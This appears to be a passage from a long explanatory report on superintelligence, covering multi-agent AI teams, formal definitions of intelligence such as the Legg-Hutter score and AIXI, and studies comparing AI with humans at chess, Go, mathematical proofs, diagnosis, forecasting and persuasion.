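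According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. They asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave smoothly and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available partway through, they switched the agents to it.

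A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The credit is in dispute because OpenAI began after hearing rumors about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but in its announcement it did not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

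The effort depended on copying a model thousands of times and upgrading the copies mid-job. But the agents had to share what they found by writing to each other, as people do. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with. Each agent averaged 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents seem to have spent most of their time working alone. One agent writing at the same average rate would have taken about a century to produce as much text.

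It is hard to tell how much the teamwork mattered. OpenAI did not report how well a single agent would have done, or 10,000 agents that could not communicate. The model was also new and much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. Brown gave most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. Agents trained to work in teams easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the job.

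### Why doesn't everyone just add more copies?

Companies face a similar question about people. A bigger firm can divide its work more finely, but its staff spend more time in meetings and misunderstand each other more often. Imas and colleagues model this by separating competence, which is how good workers are at their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, output per worker in a team of size *m* is

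*L* × exp(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1).

Here *L* is the team's competence, *φ* measures the benefit of dividing up the work and *y* measures coordination. The benefit of dividing up the work grows quickly at first and then levels off. If *y* is less than 1, the last factor keeps shrinking as the team grows, so output per worker eventually falls. It is highest at a team size of

*φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1.

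Imas and colleagues set *φ* at 1.75 and give coders and writers a *y* of 0.75, so the best team has six members. The best team would have about 57 members if *y* were 0.97 and 174 if it were 0.99. If *y* is above 1, there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI with this level of coordination "supercooperative".

According to the formula, the best team size does not depend on how competent the copies are, because making every copy ten times more competent would multiply the output of a team of any size by ten. In the example, AI that is better than every human at both coding and writing still works best in teams of about seven copies.

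Copies might coordinate better than people because they have identical weights, can pass on all of their work instead of a summary, and have no careers to protect. Imas and colleagues leave open whether AI will ever become supercooperative, and say that their scenarios are not forecasts. They also call the formula a little "ad hoc", so the exact team sizes don't mean much.

Current AI teams seem well short of this level. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse on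 tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently with no checks, but by a factor of 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work.

Extra copies could still help despite these results. The experiments fixed the total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing power than an agent working alone. Someone who can afford more hardware can give every new copy a full budget. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance.

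Copies that think alike may add very little, however. In 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements showing that people pulling on a rope each pulled less hard as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fitted the same type of curve to Ringelmann's data and to results from language models that debate the answers to test questions. On this curve, a group of *N* does the work of *N*ᵗ individuals. For the rope-pullers, *t* was 0.55, so eight people pulled about as hard as three would separately. For the language models, *t* was 0.13 on one test and 0.01 on another, so eight models did the work of 1.3 models on the first test and barely more than one on the second. Bertalanič and Fortuna compare the shapes of the curves and do not claim that the models reduced their effort. Debating a single question also makes it hard for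 a team to do better than an individual, because there is little work to divide.

Imas and colleagues also report results from the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that the output of AI teams grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling a team raises its output by 39% to 60%. If this pattern continued up to 10,000 agents, which is a big assumption, they would produce between about 80 and 520 times as much as one agent. Adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

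In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Studies of AI teams have similarly found that the benefits of adding agents can level off or even reverse. According to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), researchers have blamed duplicated work, too little diversity and the growing effort of coordination.

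A team can still be worth having when most members add little. Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's figures leave out one of the main benefits of a team, finishing sooner. Someone who needs an answer this week may be willing to pay for 10,000 copies even if much of their work is duplicated.

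## What would it mean to be far more intelligent than a human?

Speed and numbers are easy to compare. A machine that reaches the same answer in a tenth of the time is ten times faster, and we can count copies of a machine. Quality is harder to compare because, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by a factor. It isn't clear, for example, what a mind "ten times better than Einstein's" would be.

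Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have defined a mathematical scale of intelligence that extends past humans, but nobody can calculate where a person falls on it. A machine that beats people at practically every mental task, as Bostrom's definition requires, is ahead of them however anyone weights the tasks, so that comparison doesn't need a scale. A scale is needed only to say how far ahead the machine is, or to rank a machine that is better at some tasks and worse at others.

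### From the village idiot to Einstein

People usually deal only with other people, so they tend to picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and the last two almost touching. Distance on this line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was more intelligent. Bostrom has adopted the comparison.

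The difference between humans and chimpanzees is one reason to think intelligence could go far beyond Einstein's. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same kinds of cells, but only humans have built cities and traveled to the Moon. If a fairly modest change in the brain made that much difference, another change might make as much difference again.

Another reason is that evolution worked under limits, such as the width of the birth canal, that had nothing to do with how well a brain can think. Energy was scarce, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the energy a resting body needs. Evolution also had little time, since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only six or seven million years ago. Bostrom suggests in his 2014 book that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilization,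 because they started one about as soon as they could.

Human brains also seem badly suited to science. Yudkowsky thinks they evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat. He notes that a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

These are good reasons to doubt that Einstein marks a limit, but the argument has weaknesses. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Hofstadter has a point if we judge by achievement, since most people could not have discovered general relativity. The comparison with apes also supports his objection. If a small difference in design separates chimpanzees from people who fly to the Moon, a small difference in design could also produce a large difference in ability between the village idiot and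 Einstein.

The comparison with apes is also weaker evidence than it looks. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but built no cities, so much of what humans have achieved depends on knowledge built up over many generations. Brains still matter, because chimpanzees raised by humans don't pick up this knowledge. But it is hard to work out how much of the gap between humans and apes comes from the brain.

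Finally, the argument doesn't establish how much room there is above human intelligence. Yudkowsky places planet-sized computers and other minds from science fiction at the right end of the line, and admits that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy.

### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that did not depend on humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that responds to what the agent does. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well it is doing.

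One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head wins an average of only 18 cents a round and guessing two wins 81 cents, so an intelligent player wins more by noticing the bias and switching sooner.

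To turn this into a single number, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results across all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could describe:

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's Legg-Hutter score. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

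There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be tried first. Someone taking an IQ test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. This weighting rewards agents that, on average, choose the simpler answer, which here is 10.

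Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 and one with a complexity of 5:

| | Simple environment (*K* = 3) | Complex environment (*K* = 5) | Legg-Hutter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Agent A's reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.103 |

Agent B has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.55. But A has the higher score because the simple environment, where B is mediocre, counts four times as much as the complex one, where B excels.

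The same weighting explains why IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low score. Chess is one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue was useless in all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would score higher just by recording which actions had worked and usually repeating the best one, because this helps at least a little in almost every environment.

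A simple environment can be hard. The rules of Go are short, for example, but playing it well is difficult. A very complicated environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The weights are the most disputed part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If another language could describe the complex environment above in 4 bits instead of 5, and the simple one still took 3, B would score 0.131 and A 0.125, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the language is simple, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the problem.

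The score is also a poor guide to how much more a superintelligence could do. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. If a person scored 0.5, nothing could score more than twice as high, however much more it could accomplish. A task that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or about 125 characters of text, has a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. If a machine succeeded at one such task where every human had failed, its score would barely rise unless the same ability also helped in many other environments.

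### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is called AIXI. Hutter had defined it before he and Legg devised the score, and they based the score on it. AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every computable environment that it might be in and gives each a starting probability of 2^(−*K*).
2. It updates these probabilities to fit everything it has observed so far.
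3. For each action it could take, it works out what might follow in each environment, as far into the future as rewards matter.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

In the coin game, AIXI would start by considering fair coins, biased coins and every other computable pattern. After a long run of double heads, it would put most of its probability on environments that favor heads. It tries something new whenever the information is likely to lead to more reward later, so it needs no separate rule about when to experiment.

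AIXI is optimal only on average. As Genewein and colleagues explain, a specialized program can do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually does better as the set grows broader. AIXI also cannot overcome chance. With fair coins, it and a sensible child would both win an average of 50 cents a round.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result means ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Even if someone supplied the values of *K*, working through every possible future would take far too much computation.

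Researchers can write programs that approximate AIXI and get closer to it with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, which makes them impractical. Legg and Veness (2011) caution in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the score's definition into a practical test is also not straightforward. A tester can sample only some of the environments and has to choose a language to describe them in.

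AIXI also can't represent a world that contains AIXI, because it models only computable environments and is not computable itself. It treats itself as outside the world it acts on. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this limitation.

The theory may still be relevant to real systems. AIXI combines a predictor with a planner, and companies train language models mainly to predict text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this training can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which engineers could add planning. They take this as some reason to think current methods could go well beyond human level, but they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive.

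AIXI shows that "more intelligent than any human" can have a precise meaning, but not how large the gap is. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and wondered whether the score would be much higher than that of some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. No one knows how close to AIXI a machine that engineers could build would get, either. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the scale only loosely, placing human-level AI and superintelligence at different points along it without giving either a number.

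### Should intelligence mean learning quickly?

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at a known task by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of practice. After 45,000 years' worth of play, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat some of the best human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

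Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the test was from the practice. If two people each practice an unfamiliar game for ten hours, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent by this definition, at least for games of that sort.

A language model trained on trillions of words may score higher on an exam than a student who has read a few hundred books. But the student may have learned far more from each book, so the model could be less intelligent than the student in Chollet's sense.

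Legg and Hutter's measure partly reflects learning speed, because an agent that learns slowly loses rewards while it learns. But they deliberately leave out how much computation an agent uses. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

The two sides disagree more sharply about whether one scale could cover every possible mind. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit, but even the fittest person can't survive on Venus. He thinks human intelligence is likewise general only across the kinds of task that humans care about. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of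 the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but effectively can't in four.

Chollet therefore wants to compare machines with humans on tasks that humans can do, and he designed a set of grid puzzles called ARC for this purpose. The puzzles assume only the basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that such a test may be too narrow, measuring skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

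Even so, Chollet sees no reason to assume that humans learn as efficiently as possible, and he accepts that a machine might learn faster or handle a wider range of tasks. His examples of human weakness support Yudkowsky's view that intelligence can exceed the human level, though Chollet rejects a universal scale for measuring it.

The better definition depends on what someone wants to predict. For a task with plenty of data, such as a video game, it makes little practical difference that a machine needed 45,000 years of play if its developers could simulate them in months. Learning efficiency matters more when data is scarce, as in a new kind of war or the first outbreak of a disease.

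### What about people with tools?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject diagrams like Yudkowsky's. They argue that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They also think the diagrams leave out humans' special ability to use tools and make other intelligences part of their own. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

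If humans can use any technology when they are compared with AI, it is almost impossible for them to lose. A person with a computer can do far more than a person without one, but a driver also travels as fast as the car, and nobody concludes that cars are no faster than people. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Their standard therefore limits the human experts to the technology of 2010.

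A more informative test would be whether people can still improve the system's results. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that does equally well with or without the help of a large group of humans. Chess programs already meet this test within chess, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person teamed with one can hardly do better than accept its moves. They attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas, and they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

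They argue that humans are already close to the best possible performance on some tasks because the rest is luck, as in the coin game. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is easier to test, since forecasters can record their probabilities and compare them with what happens. If AI systems pulled well ahead of teams of trained forecasters, that would show the humans had not been near the limit.

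The argument for superintelligence doesn't depend on ranking intelligence on a single scale, although the objection to doing so is reasonable. A decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete, even if people disagree about how many points a second in the sprint is worth. The objection is stronger for present AI systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

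### Can people already understand anything?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that no mind could be fundamentally more intelligent than a human. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, he starts from the computer science result that a simple computer can run any program a more advanced one can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can also follow the steps of any program, so Deutsch concludes that people differ from other thinking machines only in speed and memory. People can increase both by using the same technology as the machines.

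Deutsch says the same about understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if understanding an idea took a special piece of brain, that piece would be a kind of computer, so engineers could build an artificial version and connect it to a brain that lacked one. He guesses that an ape could have a fully human mind if someone rewired its neurons in enough detail. On this view, humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain.

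Patel asked whether the village idiot could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, people are limited by what they have learned and what they want to learn, not by their hardware. Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies in which identical twins raised in different families had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured factor might explain the similarity, but did not say what it might be.

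A more basic problem with the argument is how long the work would take. Carlsmith's central estimate is that a computer needs 10¹⁵ operations to match one second of a brain's work. A person who did one operation per second on paper, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. Deutsch accepts that people can't do such things unaided, and that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe. But for most purposes, a task that takes 32 million years is impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues more generally, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that it matters philosophically how efficiently a machine can compute something, and not only whether it can.

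Memory raises a similar difficulty. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter points out that only a computer with unlimited memory is truly universal. A brain is finite, so some theories may be too large for anyone to hold in mind, and limited memory would then limit which ideas a person can have.

Following a program's steps is also different from understanding the program. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers make sense to Chinese speakers, but he doesn't understand them. Someone carrying out a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position. Another commenter in the discussion argues that any understanding would belong to the whole system of person and paper. The person would be only a small part of that system and might not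 be able to explain or use the result.

The same commenter grants that a person whose brain slowly merged with better hardware could come to understand anything. That may be enough for Deutsch's claim, which is about what people could become, but it gives no reason to think that people as they are now could keep up with a machine. *Superintelligence 5* describes quality superintelligence as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, whereas Deutsch's argument is about what humans could do in principle. Even if machines could only ever surpass us in speed and memory, they could still qualify as speed superintelligences.

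Limits on computing also apply to machines, though. Suppose each added city doubles the number of steps needed to find the best delivery route. A computer a million times faster could then handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. Genewein and colleagues note that such limits often describe the worst case, and programs can often find a nearly perfect answer with far less work. How much a faster or better mind gains therefore depends on the problem and on whether a good answer is enough.

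## How far past human performance have machines gone?

A world champion could expect to lose almost every game of a long match against the best chess or Go program. In 2026, AI also proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, and in a simulated test it correctly diagnosed very hard medical cases more than twice as often as physicians. But the best AI forecasters are only about level with the best human ones, and when researchers gave AI agents open-ended research questions, experts rejected the resulting papers. Human ability is therefore not a general limit on machines, but how far they exceed it depends on the task, partly because some tasks leave little room to improve on what people already do.

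### Chess and Go

Chess has the clearest measure of how far ahead machines are. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 100-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.64, a 400-point advantage gives 0.91 and an 800-point advantage gives 0.99.

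The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer chess lists. At his peak, Carlsen could therefore have expected about 1.6 points from 100 games against one of them, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. This estimate is rough because the programs' ratings come almost entirely from games against each other. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful, and a rating 25% higher than Carlsen's does not make a program 25% better.

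Chess programs took about 30 years to pass through the range of human ability. In 1967, a program called Mac Hack played in human tournaments at about the level of an ordinary club player. A year later, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. As world champion, he beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch the following year. For some time after that, a strong player working with a program could still beat a program alone, but by about 2013 the human partner added little.

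Progress in Go was slower for decades. A program first beat a beginner in 1968, but in 1998 a strong amateur could still give one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and win. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion. By May 2017, later versions had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. DeepMind gave the next version, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,185 at a time when the best humans were at about 3,700. Under the rating formula, a human champion would win about one game in 5,000. DeepMind calculated the rating from games between programs, so the exact number is an extrapolation.

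AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves and learned only from games against itself. Researchers had needed decades to find this method, but once training began, the program passed through the whole range of human skill at Go in 36 hours. By then it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

These ratings describe average results, and a player who knows about a program's blind spot can do far better.

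### When is there no room left?

In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's research team proved that perfect play leads to a draw in checkers too. The same is probably true of chess, where the strongest programs draw with each other so often that tournament organizers make them start from lopsided positions.

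Chess programs can easily beat Magnus Carlsen because even he is far from playing perfectly. A limit on possible performance keeps the gap between machines and people small only if people are already close to that limit, and it can be hard to tell how close they are until a machine surpasses them.

Exams also can't measure ability beyond their maximum score. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, has six problems worth 42 points in all. The best AI result was 28 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100%, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV, so the exam can't show whether the systems are better than those students, though they may be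 much better.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems are a harder test. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The hypothesis had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these points lie on one line, apart from some exceptions that mathematicians already understand.

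On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the language OpenAI had also used to check its Navier–Stokes proof. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

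The communities had to rule out several kinds of mistake. A proof can be valid but prove something easier than the intended theorem, so they used two independent tools to confirm that the statement matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. The checking software could have a bug, so they ran several independent checkers, including two with formal proofs that they never accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

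*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks of the Riemann hypothesis proof. All 175,187 files passed, and the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an unproved assumption. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

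The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the listing is no reason to doubt the proof.

On this problem, AI and a mathematician together got further than anyone had in 167 years. It is less clear how far the AI would have got alone. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he kept up until then. He also said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mint reports that his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

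One proof doesn't give a success rate either, because that requires counting the problems AI tried and failed to solve. But Genewein and colleagues list other examples: hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in a single batch, and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones.

### Diagnosing patients on paper

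In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the share of cases that each diagnosed correctly:

| Type of case | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
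| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the very hard cases, the physicians could use reference materials and were still wrong nearly four times as often as the AI. On the typical cases, the AI's lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better.

These margins are large, but the comparison favors the AI in some ways. A simulated patient answers every question from a case file, while a doctor in an emergency room also has to notice that someone looks pale, examine them, and work out which parts of a confused story matter. Rare and difficult cases usually end up with specialists, and the study doesn't show how the AI would do against a specialist in the right field. It also tested only diagnosis, so finding out whether AI would make patients healthier would require trying it in hospitals.

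Even so, the physicians worked on the same simulated cases, and most patients see a generalist first. The study is good evidence that AI can reason from a written medical record better than generalists can.

### Can AI forecast better than people?

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become much better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because most of the error left in good human forecasts comes from chance.

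The arithmetic of forecasting makes this plausible. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose the available evidence makes an event 70% likely. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

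and nobody with the same evidence can do better on average. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Being wrong by ten percentage points costs only 0.01, so a perfect forecaster would barely beat a fairly good one.

Better evidence moves the limit, however. If early returns from polling stations raise the probability from 70% to 95%, a forecaster who reads them has an expected score of about 0.05. AI can read far more than a person can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster thinks AI still has worse judgment than people but makes up for it by doing a week of human research in half an hour.

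AI forecasters started far behind human ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform answering 50% to every question. It also reports that on ForecastBench, a later benchmark where lower scores are better, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096, the general public scored about 0.121, and the best models at the time were close to the public.

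The newest direct comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Each season, its professional forecasters, or "Pros", answer the same questions as many bots, and Metaculus compares the Pros as a team with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
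|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was nearly a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, but Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

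Other evidence also points to rough equality. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held up so far, because AI has not pulled clearly ahead. But the results don't yet support their reason for making it. AI should catch up with people and then stop if they are near the limit, or keep going if they aren't, and the scores so far would look the same either way. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027, so the next few seasons should help to settle the matter, though not completely. Metaculus also asks about science, technology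 and health, while the prediction was about geopolitics.

In at least one kind of forecasting, the people tested seem to have performed far below what is possible. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models to predict how well 30 technology projects would do on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while the projects were still raising money. They compared each predicted ranking with the actual one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model scored 0.74. Teams of humans and AI did no better than the best model alone, which is some evidence against the view that people working with AI will always keep up with it. But with only 30 projects and several models, the best model's score may be partly due to luck.

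AI still seems to be worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. People choosing a policy often need answers to such questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think it has improved since then but remains worse than top superforecasters.

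### Can AI out-argue a champion debater?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuasion, but only about persuading people to act against their self-interest. They were unimpressed by experiments in which people merely said whether they believed a claim, or gave a £20 bonus to charity, which people often donate to anyway.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

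The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for their research, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI moved them 4.6 points further, an effect more than 50% larger. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

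Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 returning debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written instead. The debaters became about one point more persuasive, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The debaters had written replies of about 54 words and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced almost 300 words nearly instantly. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

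This result counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that the limits on human speed are irrelevant in most areas, but here speed and volume seem to explain the AI's entire lead. The result also suggests that people were not close to the limit of persuasion, because the AI changed minds 50% more than world-class debaters did.

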